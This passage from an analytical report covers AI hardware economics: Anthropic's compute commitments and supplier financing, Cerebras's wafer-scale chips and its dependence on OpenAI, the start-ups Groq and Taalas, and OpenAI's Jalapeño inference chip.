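| SpaceXAI, into 2029 | $120.5 billion | Ceiling | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
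| More TPU capacity, 2028–31 | $125–150 billion | Estimate, outside the $900.9 billion | Depends on delivery, price and other conditions |

The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or about 31% of the total. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) that an earlier amendment gave a slightly lower total, of which $213.8 billion came from agreements that could still be terminated or had unmet conditions. Some suppliers, for example, still had to secure financing, a site or a permit.

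The sums most clearly tied to TPUs are Google's minimum and the estimate for extra TPU capacity in 2028–31, which together total $246 billion to $271 billion. Some of the minimum may pay for Nvidia GPUs, which Google's cloud also rents out. The minimum rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment of 2 November.

Anthropic also rents chips outside the big clouds. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, partners find the land and power and run the data centre, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic owns very little of this hardware. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next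 to $321.4 Billion*). The landlords and chip owners can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It risks losing customers to competitors if it buys too little and being unable to pay if it buys too much. Amodei says the company plans for slow growth, near the tenth percentile of what it expects.

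Buying too little compute has already cost Anthropic money. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its bill for compute and infrastructure. It says this capacity costs significantly more than it would under a multi-year contract. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this spending and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme were the main reasons a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss in the third. A company that expects to grow will sign a longer contract to get the discount, and the supplier can borrow against that contract.

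### The chip supplier lends the rent

Since March 2026, Broadcom has had an agreement to accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) from Anthropic in place of rent on leased chips. Anthropic can't draw the money as cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach, and that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter.

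A note for $1 billion of rent at 9% would therefore grow to

1 × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 ≈ $1.56 billion

after five years. At 13% it would reach $1.90 billion. Anthropic gets to use the chips while it builds up revenue, and Broadcom books business that a customer paying cash might have delayed. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*.

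Broadcom has also brought in outside lenders. In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion for a special purpose vehicle, a new company set up to buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the assets. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which is repaid only after the first. Broadcom has promised to support the chips' resale value up to the amount of the first-lien debt.

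Anthropic signs a lease, and lenders rely on that lease when they lend money to the financing vehicle. The vehicle pays Broadcom, which orders chips from TSMC, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an earlier vehicle that bought TPUs for Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

Google and Amazon also finance their customer Anthropic, but they do it by buying its shares. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March and offered to buy up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion in April and offered to buy another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion that depend on how much computing capacity is in place.

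### Who loses if demand falls

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, while its own obligations are more than 80 times that.

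A rough calculation shows how much growth Anthropic needs. Suppose that revenue stays at its third-quarter level of $17.0 billion until the end of 2030. Over those 17 quarters, the company would take in $288 billion. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit. It has since raised another $81.3 billion, a record for a first share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Costs other than compute, leaving out the donation charge, run at about $5.7 billion a quarter, or $96 billion over the period. So

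288 + 132 + 15 + 81 − 96 = $420 billion

would have to cover obligations of $451.6 billion, a shortfall of about $32 billion. Cancelling the SpaceXAI agreements might be enough to close it, if the filing counts them at full value. If revenue halved and stayed there, the gap would be about $176 billion, and Anthropic would have to find new investors or renegotiate. The calculation ignores taxes, interest and any contract that Anthropic signs from now on, but it suggests that the company could survive a few flat years and not a collapse.

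In a collapse, the cloud companies would have a legal right to their minimum payments, but an insolvent customer may not be able to pay them. They would still own the data centres and could use the chips themselves or rent them out. Their shares in Anthropic would lose value at the same time. The remaining money from Google might also stop arriving just when Anthropic needed it, since Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

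Broadcom is more exposed if Anthropic stops paying. It holds Anthropic's notes in place of rent, has guaranteed debt backed by the chips, and would lose a customer that Mizuho analysts expect to bring in $42 billion in 2027. The $63 billion vehicle could, for example, have $50 billion of first-lien debt and $13 billion of second-lien debt. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for $30 billion, the first-lien lenders would take all of it, Broadcom would owe them up to $20 billion more, and Blackstone would get nothing. The banks are therefore relying on Broadcom's credit as much as on Anthropic's.

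The price lenders could get for the chips depends partly on what new hardware costs. If price-performance improves by 35% to 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, new hardware matching the computing power of a $63 billion system would cost $28 billion to $35 billion after two years and $9 billion to $14 billion after five. Old chips can sell for more than that when chips are scarce, as they are now, but lenders would be selling because demand had fallen, and probably at the same time as other sellers. TPUs also have fewer possible buyers than Nvidia's GPUs, because most companies have written their software for Nvidia's chips.

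Suppliers have lent on this scale before. In the late 1990s Lucent and Nortel lent to young telephone companies that bought their equipment. The loans made demand look stronger than it was, and the lenders lost billions when their customers failed. Anthropic, whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year, is in better shape than those customers were. Still, Broadcom's reported sales to Anthropic are strong partly because Broadcom itself provides credit.

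### How much of this is for training

It would be natural to assume that Anthropic needs all this hardware to train bigger models. Its own figures support that only in part. Compute cost it $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn gives $2.4 billion as the cost of serving customers, which would be 27% of the bill. (Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, but that can't all be compute if the total was $8.9 billion.)

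Spending on research has also been growing faster than spending on customers. The cost of serving customers rose 135% from the first half of 2025, so it must have been about $1.0 billion then. Zinner notes that total compute spending in that period was about twice revenue, or roughly $2.3 billion. Customers' share of compute spending therefore fell from about 44% to 27% in a year. Some of that fall could come from cheaper inference, since using less computation for each answer lowers the cost of serving the same customers.

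"Research and development" covers far more than the training runs that produce new models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments, trial runs and models that the public never saw, rather than to the final training runs of released models. If final runs took, say, a fifth of Anthropic's research compute, they would account for about 15% of its total compute bill.

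Many of the experiments are smaller training runs, but researchers also use a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training then favours the attempts that worked, so much of the computing time goes to generating answers. AI agents that write code and run experiments for the company's staff also use inference, and their use may grow quickly. Anthropic warned investors that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the automation of AI research as the core of the company's business plan.

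Developing new models accounts for most of Anthropic's demand, while final training runs probably account for a small part. Because customers pay Anthropic, lenders and investors believe it can afford the rest of its compute. The mix of uses also affects which chips sell. A chip that is only good at inference can serve customers and do much of the research, and a company can move TPUs between uses as its needs change.

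In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. (The 71% given earlier measures ownership of chips, not use.) Other companies use the rest for their own models, for advertising and recommendations, and to serve cloud customers of every size. Frontier training can therefore explain why designers build chips for large linked systems, but it can't by itself explain total sales.

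### How long fourfold growth can last

Epoch AI uses those shares to argue that the leading developers will run out of compute to take from other users, so they can't keep quadrupling their compute every year unless yearly spending more than doubles.

Suppose the five developers started with 40% of the world's AI compute, and the total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as the computing power of new chips does now. If the developers' compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, their share would rise by a factor of 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 a year and reach 100% in just under two years. If they started at 25%, it would take about three years. In practice they would hit the limit earlier, since other companies won't give up all their chips.

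After that, total supply has to grow fourfold as well. With price-performance improving by 49% a year, spending must rise by

4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year

At the slower estimate of 35%, spending must triple. If capital spending on AI grew 2.7-fold a year, it would go from nearly $1 trillion now to about $7 trillion in two years, or roughly 6% of world output.

Cheaper hardware is the most obvious way the argument could fail. If spending only doubled each year, price-performance would also have to double each year to give fourfold growth. Nothing in the past decade suggests that it will, but a switch to custom chips could help for a while because it removes part of Nvidia's margin. If developers moved all their work to chips that cost half as much for the same performance, while spending doubled each year and price-performance improved by the usual 49%, the one-time saving would sustain fourfold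 growth for a little over two years. The real saving from TPUs is probably smaller, since Google and Broadcom both take a profit. A worse memory shortage would have the opposite effect, making each unit of compute more expensive.

Spending could also keep growing faster than it seems it should. Anthropic's compute bill almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, then rose another 77% between the second and third quarters. High prices for short-term capacity inflate the latest figures, so Anthropic's computing power grew more slowly than its bill.

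Anthropic's signed contracts imply slower growth. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is about 1.8 times its annualized compute spending in the third quarter. Over the following three and a quarter years, its obligations average $117 billion a year. Smoothed out, the schedule rises by only about 26% a year. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before 2030, but to match Epoch AI's condition it would have to add hundreds of billions of dollars in obligations and find suppliers and lenders willing to agree to them.

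## Cerebras and other start-ups with unusual chip designs

Google could count on its own services to use its TPUs, but a start-up has to win customers from Nvidia. A chip only a little better than a GPU isn't worth the trouble of switching software, so several start-ups have tried the more drastic approach of eliminating the slow transfer of data between processor and memory. The largest is Cerebras, a Californian company founded in 2016, which makes each processor out of an entire silicon wafer.

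### Why Cerebras keeps the wafer whole

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a design on a round wafer 30 centimetres across and then saw them apart. The printing machine exposes only a small field at a time, which limits ordinary chips to about 840 square millimetres. When a model needs more than one chip, data has to travel between them through cables and switches, which takes extra time and energy.

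Cerebras avoids many of these crossings by not cutting the wafer. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020) describes the first version as 84 identical chips in a 7-by-12 grid, with wires printed across the gaps where a saw would normally cut. The current design, the WSE-3, is a square 215 millimetres on a side. It has 900,000 small cores, and each exchanges messages only with its four immediate neighbours, according to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026).

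Earlier attempts at wafer-sized chips failed commercially, and manufacturing faults are a big part of the reason. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses a rate of 0.001 defects per square millimetre. If defects land at random, a chip of area A has none with probability e^(−0.001 × A). For a chip the size of an H100 (814 square millimetres) and for the whole wafer (46,225), that gives

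e^(−0.814) ≈ 44%

e^(−46.2) ≈ 10^(−20)

Every wafer has faults, about 46 on average, so Cerebras designed its chip to work despite them. A core and its memory take up only about 0.05 square millimetres, so 46 faults in 46 different cores disable 0.005% of the wafer. The wafer also has spare cores and links. If a core is faulty, the links connect its neighbours directly and a spare core brings the row back to full length, so software can still use a complete grid. Memory makers have used the same technique for years.

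Nvidia can switch off faulty cores too, but an H100's cores are much bigger, so each fault wastes more silicon. The comparison puts the wafer's advantage at 164-fold for the cores alone, but about half of the wafer is memory and wiring. For the whole wafer, the comparison gives an expected yield similar to that of a large ordinary chip.

### What on-chip memory gains and loses

Each core has 48 kilobytes of SRAM, a very fast kind of memory that sits on the same silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic. Together, the cores can read 21 petabytes a second. In its share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) notes that this is 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. The wafer also has about 29 times as much silicon, so its bandwidth per square millimetre is about 90 times the B200's.

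SRAM takes up a lot of room, though. The whole wafer holds 44 gigabytes, while a single B300 has 288. Cerebras has also found it hard to add more.

| Processor | First systems | TSMC process | Cores | On-chip memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 2020 | 16 nm | 380,000 | 18 GB | – |
| WSE-2 | 2022 | 7 nm | 850,000 | 40 GB | 20 PB/s |
| WSE-3 | 2024 | 5 nm | 900,000 | 44 GB | 21 PB/s |
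| WSE-3 Turbo | 2026 | 5 nm | 900,000 | 44 GB | 43.2 PB/s |

The step from 7 to 5 nanometres brought only 10% more memory, because SRAM cells have nearly stopped shrinking. The Turbo, which ServeTheHome describes as a faster version of the WSE-3, added no memory. Cerebras sells it in the CS-4, a rack of three wafers that came out in August 2026. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the doubled speed to a higher clock rate and more power, at about the same cost per wafer. According to ServeTheHome, Cerebras has also claimed ten times as many tokens per watt as the previous system. Doubling both speed and power would leave tokens per watt unchanged, so that claim must rest on some other change or on a favourable workload.

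The published arithmetic speeds also need careful reading. Cerebras rates the WSE-3 at 125 petaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, but this is a "sparse" figure, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that the company has given no figure for ordinary, "dense" arithmetic. For the WSE-2, TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives a dense figure of 7.5 petaFLOP/s, a tenth of that chip's sparse rating. If the same ratio holds, the WSE-3 reaches about 12.5 petaFLOP/s and the Turbo about 25, or as much as six of Nvidia's Rubin chips. TechInsights found that the WSE-2 did less arithmetic per watt and per unit of area than leading GPUs, and added that this matters less when memory is the bottleneck.

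The best independent evidence of Cerebras's speed is an October 2024 test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which measured 2,100 tokens a second on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Cerebras said this was 16 times the speed of any known GPU service.

That is impressive, but far below what the memory bandwidth would allow. At two bytes per parameter, each token requires reading 140 gigabytes. At 21 petabytes a second this takes about 7 millionths of a second, enough for 150,000 tokens a second, so the measured speed was 1.4% of the ceiling. The model's 80 layers have to run one after another. If each layer has its own region of the wafer, most cores can do nothing for a given user at any moment, and passing results between cores also takes time. GPUs can also split the reading among several chips. The wafer's advantage in memory bandwidth was several thousandfold, but its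 advantage in speed for a single user was 16-fold.

More recent figures come from the companies themselves. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reports 750 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells as its Ultrafast mode. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* puts this at roughly 14 times the model's usual speed, which implies a usual speed of about 54 tokens a second. Part of that gap comes from OpenAI's choice of how many users each GPU serves at once, since GPUs answer each user faster when they serve fewer. Cerebras (2026) claims that the CS-4 reaches up to 30 times the speed of GPU systems.

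### Models that don't fit on a wafer

Cerebras handles large models differently for training and inference. For training, it keeps the parameters outside the wafer in a store called MemoryX. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that MemoryX sends the wafer one layer's parameters at a time, and the wafer applies them to a batch of text before the next layer arrives. During the backward pass, the wafer computes how each parameter should change and sends the result to MemoryX, which updates the parameters. MemoryX can hold up to 1.2 petabytes, which Cerebras says is enough for a model with 24 trillion parameters. Typical installations have between one and a few terabytes, according to *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026).

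This method suits training because each trip serves a great many tokens. The WSE-3's outside connection carries 150 gigabytes a second. A model with 400 billion parameters, at one byte each, needs

400 / 150 ≈ 2.7 seconds

to pass through the wafer once. During that pass the wafer can apply every layer to millions of tokens of training text, and the arithmetic takes far longer than the transfer. A user waiting for an answer would get one token every 2.7 seconds.

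For inference, Cerebras therefore keeps the layers spread over several wafers. Each wafer passes on only its last layer's results, some tens of kilobytes per token. According to StorageReview, the CS-4 links neighbouring systems directly, without a switch. But customers have to pay for much more silicon to get the speed. The 400-billion-parameter model fills ten wafers before any conversations are stored, while two B300s would hold it with room to spare.

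One way to spread the cost is to use wafers only where they help most. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so each fetch of the parameters serves thousands of them and fast memory helps little. Generating the answer is slower because the tokens come one at a time. In the system that AMD announced with Cerebras, AMD's chips process the prompt and the wafers generate the answer. Cerebras expects up to five times the throughput from this split and plans a similar arrangement in Amazon's cloud for early 2027.

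### From Abu Dhabi to OpenAI

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and, by its own account, struggled to find buyers. That changed when G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, became a customer. G42 also bought a 1% stake for $40 million in 2021. MicroVentures reports that G42 supplied 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024. In 2025 G42 supplied only 24%, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in the Emirates, accounted for another 62%. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that an American national security review of the G42 connection delayed the company's first attempt to go public.

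Cerebras's revenue still grew, from $25 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025. The company reported a net profit of $238 million for 2025 only because of a $363 million accounting gain; its operations lost $146 million. Funding from private investors, including the venture firm Benchmark and the chipmaker AMD, kept the company running. Sacra records a $1.1 billion funding round in September 2025, led by Fidelity and Atreides, that valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion.

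Four months later, OpenAI ordered 750 megawatts of computing capacity. The companies first valued the order at over $10 billion, and the prospectus now gives a value of more than $20 billion. Claw Times reports that Cerebras must make 250 megawatts available each year from 2026 to 2028, and that OpenAI can buy another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030. OpenAI may cancel some or all of the order if Cerebras delivers late.

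OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to help build the data centres, and Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026) records it as a working capital loan. This reverses Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic, in which the supplier lends to the customer. OpenAI also received warrants (rights to acquire shares) for up to 33.4 million shares, but it gets all of them only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts. That much capacity would cost about $53 billion at the price of the first 750 megawatts. The shares would be worth $6.2 billion at the $185 each that investors paid in the public offering, so the warrants work like a rebate of up to about 12%.

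Cerebras went public in May 2026. It sold 30 million shares for $5.55 billion, and the total raised reached $6.4 billion after the banks used their option to buy more shares. The offer price valued the company at about $42 billion, five times its valuation eight months earlier. Burke (2026), in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, had questioned whether Cerebras could move beyond selling hardware to state-backed buyers.

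By November, Cerebras's shift from selling hardware to selling cloud services was well under way. Cloud revenue reached $142 million in the third quarter, up 265% in a year, while hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Cerebras still lost money. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports a $26 billion backlog of orders and new agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. The backlog had grown by only about $1 billion since August, so these deals are probably still small.

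OpenAI's order must account for roughly three-quarters of that backlog. Cerebras used to depend on two Emirati customers and now depends on OpenAI, which is also having its own chip designed. The OpenAI contract makes it harder to find other customers, because it bars Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors. Limited capacity also restricts sales to others. In August Cerebras had a little over 600 megawatts running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and it has to provide OpenAI with 500 megawatts by then. If other customers want more than the remaining 100 or so, they will have to house the machines themselves or wait for new sites.

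### Groq and Taalas

Groq also keeps everything in on-chip memory, but on chips of ordinary size. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, had worked on Google's first TPU. Groq's first chip had about 230 megabytes of SRAM, so a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, needs at least 305 chips. On most hardware, data takes a slightly variable time to travel between chips, so each chip wastes time waiting or checking. Groq removed the parts that make timing unpredictable, such as caches. Its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, can then schedule the exact clock tick when every number leaves one chip and reaches the next, which lets hundreds of chips work in sequence.

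This design is a bet that future models will keep a predictable order of operations and that customers will pay for quick answers from a rack of chips that runs only one model. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to predict because the choice of sub-network depends on the text, so the compiler has to allow for every possible choice.

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross and other senior staff, reportedly for about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation that September. Groq formally remained a separate company, but its design is now part of Nvidia's product line. According to Fortune (2026), analysts and investors expected the deal to raise the value of other chip start-ups and make them more likely takeover targets. One example was d-Matrix, a Microsoft-backed firm whose chips also give up some of the GPU's flexibility for speed, and which had just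 raised $275 million.

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has gone furthest by building the model into the chip. It turns each parameter into a pattern of wiring next to the circuit that multiplies by it, so the chip doesn't have to fetch parameters from memory. A small SRAM holds the user's conversation. The company's first chip, which it showed in February 2026, runs only the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Taalas measured its speed at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. To fit the model on one chip, Taalas cut many of the parameters to 3 bits, which made the answers somewhat worse. A different model requires new chips, but only two layers of wiring change, and Taalas expects the factory to need about two months. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips.

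Taalas is betting that some models will stay useful long enough to repay the cost of making chips for them. That is plausible for routine work such as sorting documents or transcribing speech, where a customer may be happy with the same model for years. The bet looks poor at the frontier, because developers replace their best models within months and the old chips can't run the new ones. If progress slowed, hard-wired chips would become much more attractive.

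### How much investors are putting in

The data company Dealroom counted $8.3 billion of venture funding for AI chip start-ups in 2026 by April. Semiconductor Engineering counted over $8 billion for 80 companies in the first quarter. Its total overlaps with Dealroom's but covers the chip industry more widely, including design software and optical links.

A few firms raised much of the money. Cerebras raised $1.0 billion privately in the first quarter. MatX, whose two founders came from Google's chip business, raised more than $500 million from backers including the trading firm Jane Street, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026). Cerebras has since raised $6.4 billion on the stock market, nearly as much as venture investors had put into the whole field by April.

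Cerebras's history suggests that a serious attempt costs close to $1 billion, the design cost assumed in the break-even model. The company had accumulated losses of $905 million by the end of 2025, after three generations of wafer. MatX's funding round would pay for about half of that. Most start-ups with less money can afford one design and perhaps one correction to it.

### Why start-ups get inference work and little training

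Of Cerebras, Groq, d-Matrix and Taalas, only Cerebras has sold much hardware for training, and most of that went to its two customers in the Emirates. No leading developer has announced a frontier model trained on a start-up's chips. IO+ reports that European newcomers such as the Dutch firm Euclyd, which is seeking at least €100 million, are also aiming for inference, while Nvidia is firmly in control of training.

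Part of the reason is technical. A training step uses each parameter on so many tokens that fetching it takes little of the time, so very fast memory helps much less. Arithmetic per dollar and per wafer matters more, and GPUs do well on both. A wafer has room for 72 H100s, which would do about 72 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits if all of them worked. Cerebras gets perhaps 12.5 from the same area, or 25 with the Turbo. Nvidia would still get more arithmetic per wafer even if it had to discard half of its chips.

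Software is also a bigger obstacle to training on these chips than to inference. To sell inference, a start-up can adapt a handful of popular models itself and offer them over the internet, so customers send and receive text without having to program the chip. Researchers who train models change the code all the time and need every new operation to work both forward and backward. They also need to trust that a strange result comes from their idea and not from an immature compiler. Cerebras can translate models written in PyTorch, the usual programming framework, but gaps remain. Although the company advertises its speed in sparse operations, *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels* found that the Cerebras PyTorch interface stores a table of parameters in full even when most of them are zero, with a separate map of the zeros, so sparsity saves no memory there.

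Manufacturing capacity is the other obstacle, though Cerebras has some advantages here. It does not need high-bandwidth memory, the kind of advanced packaging Nvidia uses or 3-nanometre wafers, all of which are scarce. But TSMC is its only source of wafers, and in May Cerebras was still buying most of its components and manufacturing order by order, with no guaranteed volumes. In August it said it had secured the wafers it needs for continued growth. A smaller start-up has less to offer TSMC, and if its design uses high-bandwidth memory, it has to compete with Nvidia and Google for it.

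A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips at once. In May, Cerebras had more than 100 exaFLOP/s installed (an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations a second). If that is a sparse figure and the dense one is a tenth of it, all of its machines together matched about 10,000 H100s, and Grok 4's training run would have taken them 19 months at full speed.

Start-ups may get into training through reinforcement learning, since it relies heavily on inference. A model has to generate a long chain of reasoning one token at a time, so a chip that generates tokens ten times as fast lets researchers finish each round of attempts sooner. OpenAI has also agreed to design future models with Cerebras for Cerebras's future hardware, which gives the company a chance few start-ups get to escape Hooker's hardware lottery.

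## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and the use of AI in chip design

OpenAI, the customer Cerebras now depends on, is also building its own inference chip. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip, Jalapeño, in June, and its engineers described it in detail in August at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom played the same role as it does for Google's TPU and supplied the networking. It also helps some of its customers pay for their chips. TSMC makes Jalapeño on a 3-nanometre process.

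OpenAI says its own models helped design Jalapeño. If AI can design better chips, and better chips make AI more capable, each improvement could speed up the next. Jalapeño gives some early evidence of how strong that effect is.

### How the chip uses its memory

Each Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which it can read at up to 15.4 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. It peaks at 13.4 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's Rubin does 2.6 times as much arithmetic and reads memory 25% faster, but its two processor dies need 1,800 to 2,300 watts, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). Jalapeño therefore has more than twice Rubin's memory bandwidth per watt. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI designed for performance per watt because it is short of data-centre power, not money.

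Memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on how fast a group of these chips can answer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 0.5 terabytes. One rack holds 128 chips, so together they can read

128 × 15.4 ≈ 1,970 terabytes a second

1,970 / 0.5 ≈ 3,900 full readings of the model a second

If each token requires reading every parameter, a single user can get at most 3,900 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. (Tom's Hardware gets "more than 2,000" because it starts from a rounded bandwidth of more than 1,000 terabytes a second.) At two operations per parameter, 3,900 tokens a second takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The rack can do 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so serving one user would leave over 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. It would have to serve about 220 users with each read of the parameters before arithmetic became the limit. This estimate leaves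 out the stored data for each conversation, which also has to be read from memory.

Actual speeds are lower. OpenAI measured 694 tokens a second for one user on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. That isn't directly comparable with 3,900. Some of the test runs used 32 chips, which could read the whole model only about 990 times a second, but Kimi is a mixture of experts, so one user's token needs only a small part of it. In ServeTheHome's conference report, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that real speeds fall well below the bandwidth ceiling because processing units spend time waiting for data to arrive.

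Jalapeño's layout is meant to shorten that wait. OpenAI divided the chip into 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory nearby. On a GPU, a request for data goes through a complicated shared memory system, which adds delay. On Jalapeño, most requests stay within a slice, and a separate fast network combines the results from different slices. The chip does its arithmetic in systolic arrays like the TPU's, but these can handle smaller blocks of numbers, so they waste less capacity when the data doesn't divide evenly into large blocks.

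The drawback of this layout is that software has to place each parameter near the core that will use it. The chip also has to fetch data before a core needs it, and a wrong prediction leaves the core idle. OpenAI uses Codex, its AI coding tool, to search for arrangements that work well.

OpenAI also chose to run each request entirely on one kind of chip, unlike AMD and Cerebras, which use separate chips for the prompt and the answer. Splitting the work can be efficient when the mix of prompts and answers is steady, but if prompts suddenly get longer, the answer chips are idle while requests queue for the prompt chips. A split system also has to move each conversation's data between the two kinds of chip. Jalapeño keeps that data in place and switches off the circuits it doesn't need.

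### How it compares with Nvidia's chips

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) uses InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, to compare the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 Blackwell systems.

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's advantage in peak tokens per kilowatt | Fastest speed for one user, Jalapeño and Nvidia (tokens/s) |
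|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1, 670 billion | GB300 | 1.7 times | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | GB300 | 1.5 times | 694 and 182 |

OpenAI also reports a 104-fold advantage on DeepSeek R1, but only at 169 tokens a second per user, the fastest the GB300 could go. A GPU running that fast serves very few people at once, so its output per kilowatt falls sharply.

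Neither chip used speculative decoding in these runs, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When OpenAI enabled it only on the GB300, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 shrank to 1.5 times the tokens per kilowatt. The lead should grow again when OpenAI adds the technique to Jalapeño.

Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the answers were as accurate as on Nvidia's chips, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests used single questions with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Long sessions with AI agents put more strain on the software, and the SemiAnalysis team had seen no results for those. They think Rubin is a fairer comparison, since it uses the same generation of memory and reaches customers sooner. Compared with Nvidia's published July results for Rubin, Jalapeño produced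 more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. Part of Jalapeño's value per dollar comes from OpenAI paying Broadcom's profit margin, which is smaller than Nvidia's.

That is a very good result for a first chip. The break-even calculation for Nvidia's rivals assumed that a new design would reach half the performance per dollar of the GPU on sale when the design was finished. Jalapeño seems to have done much better than that.

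### Where the nine months begin

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. It believes no advanced chip of this kind has been developed faster. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the typical time at 18 to 24 months.

The comparison depends on the starting point. ServeTheHome counts the nine months from the first version of the circuit code and dates the idea for the architecture to late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Futurum Group's analyst note *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives the usual time from concept to tape-out as 18 to 24 months. Jalapeño took about a year by that measure, so OpenAI saved at least six months, but not the nine to fifteen that its headline figure suggests.

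It is harder to say how much of the time saved came from AI, because nobody designed the same chip without it. OpenAI also had plenty of money, experienced engineers and a detailed knowledge of the models the chip would run. Broadcom had spent a decade developing packaging and networking for other companies' AI chips. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, though they also credit the team, the budget and some pragmatic choices. Futurum Group is more cautious and thinks the schedule would probably be closer to the norm without OpenAI's or Broadcom's advantages.

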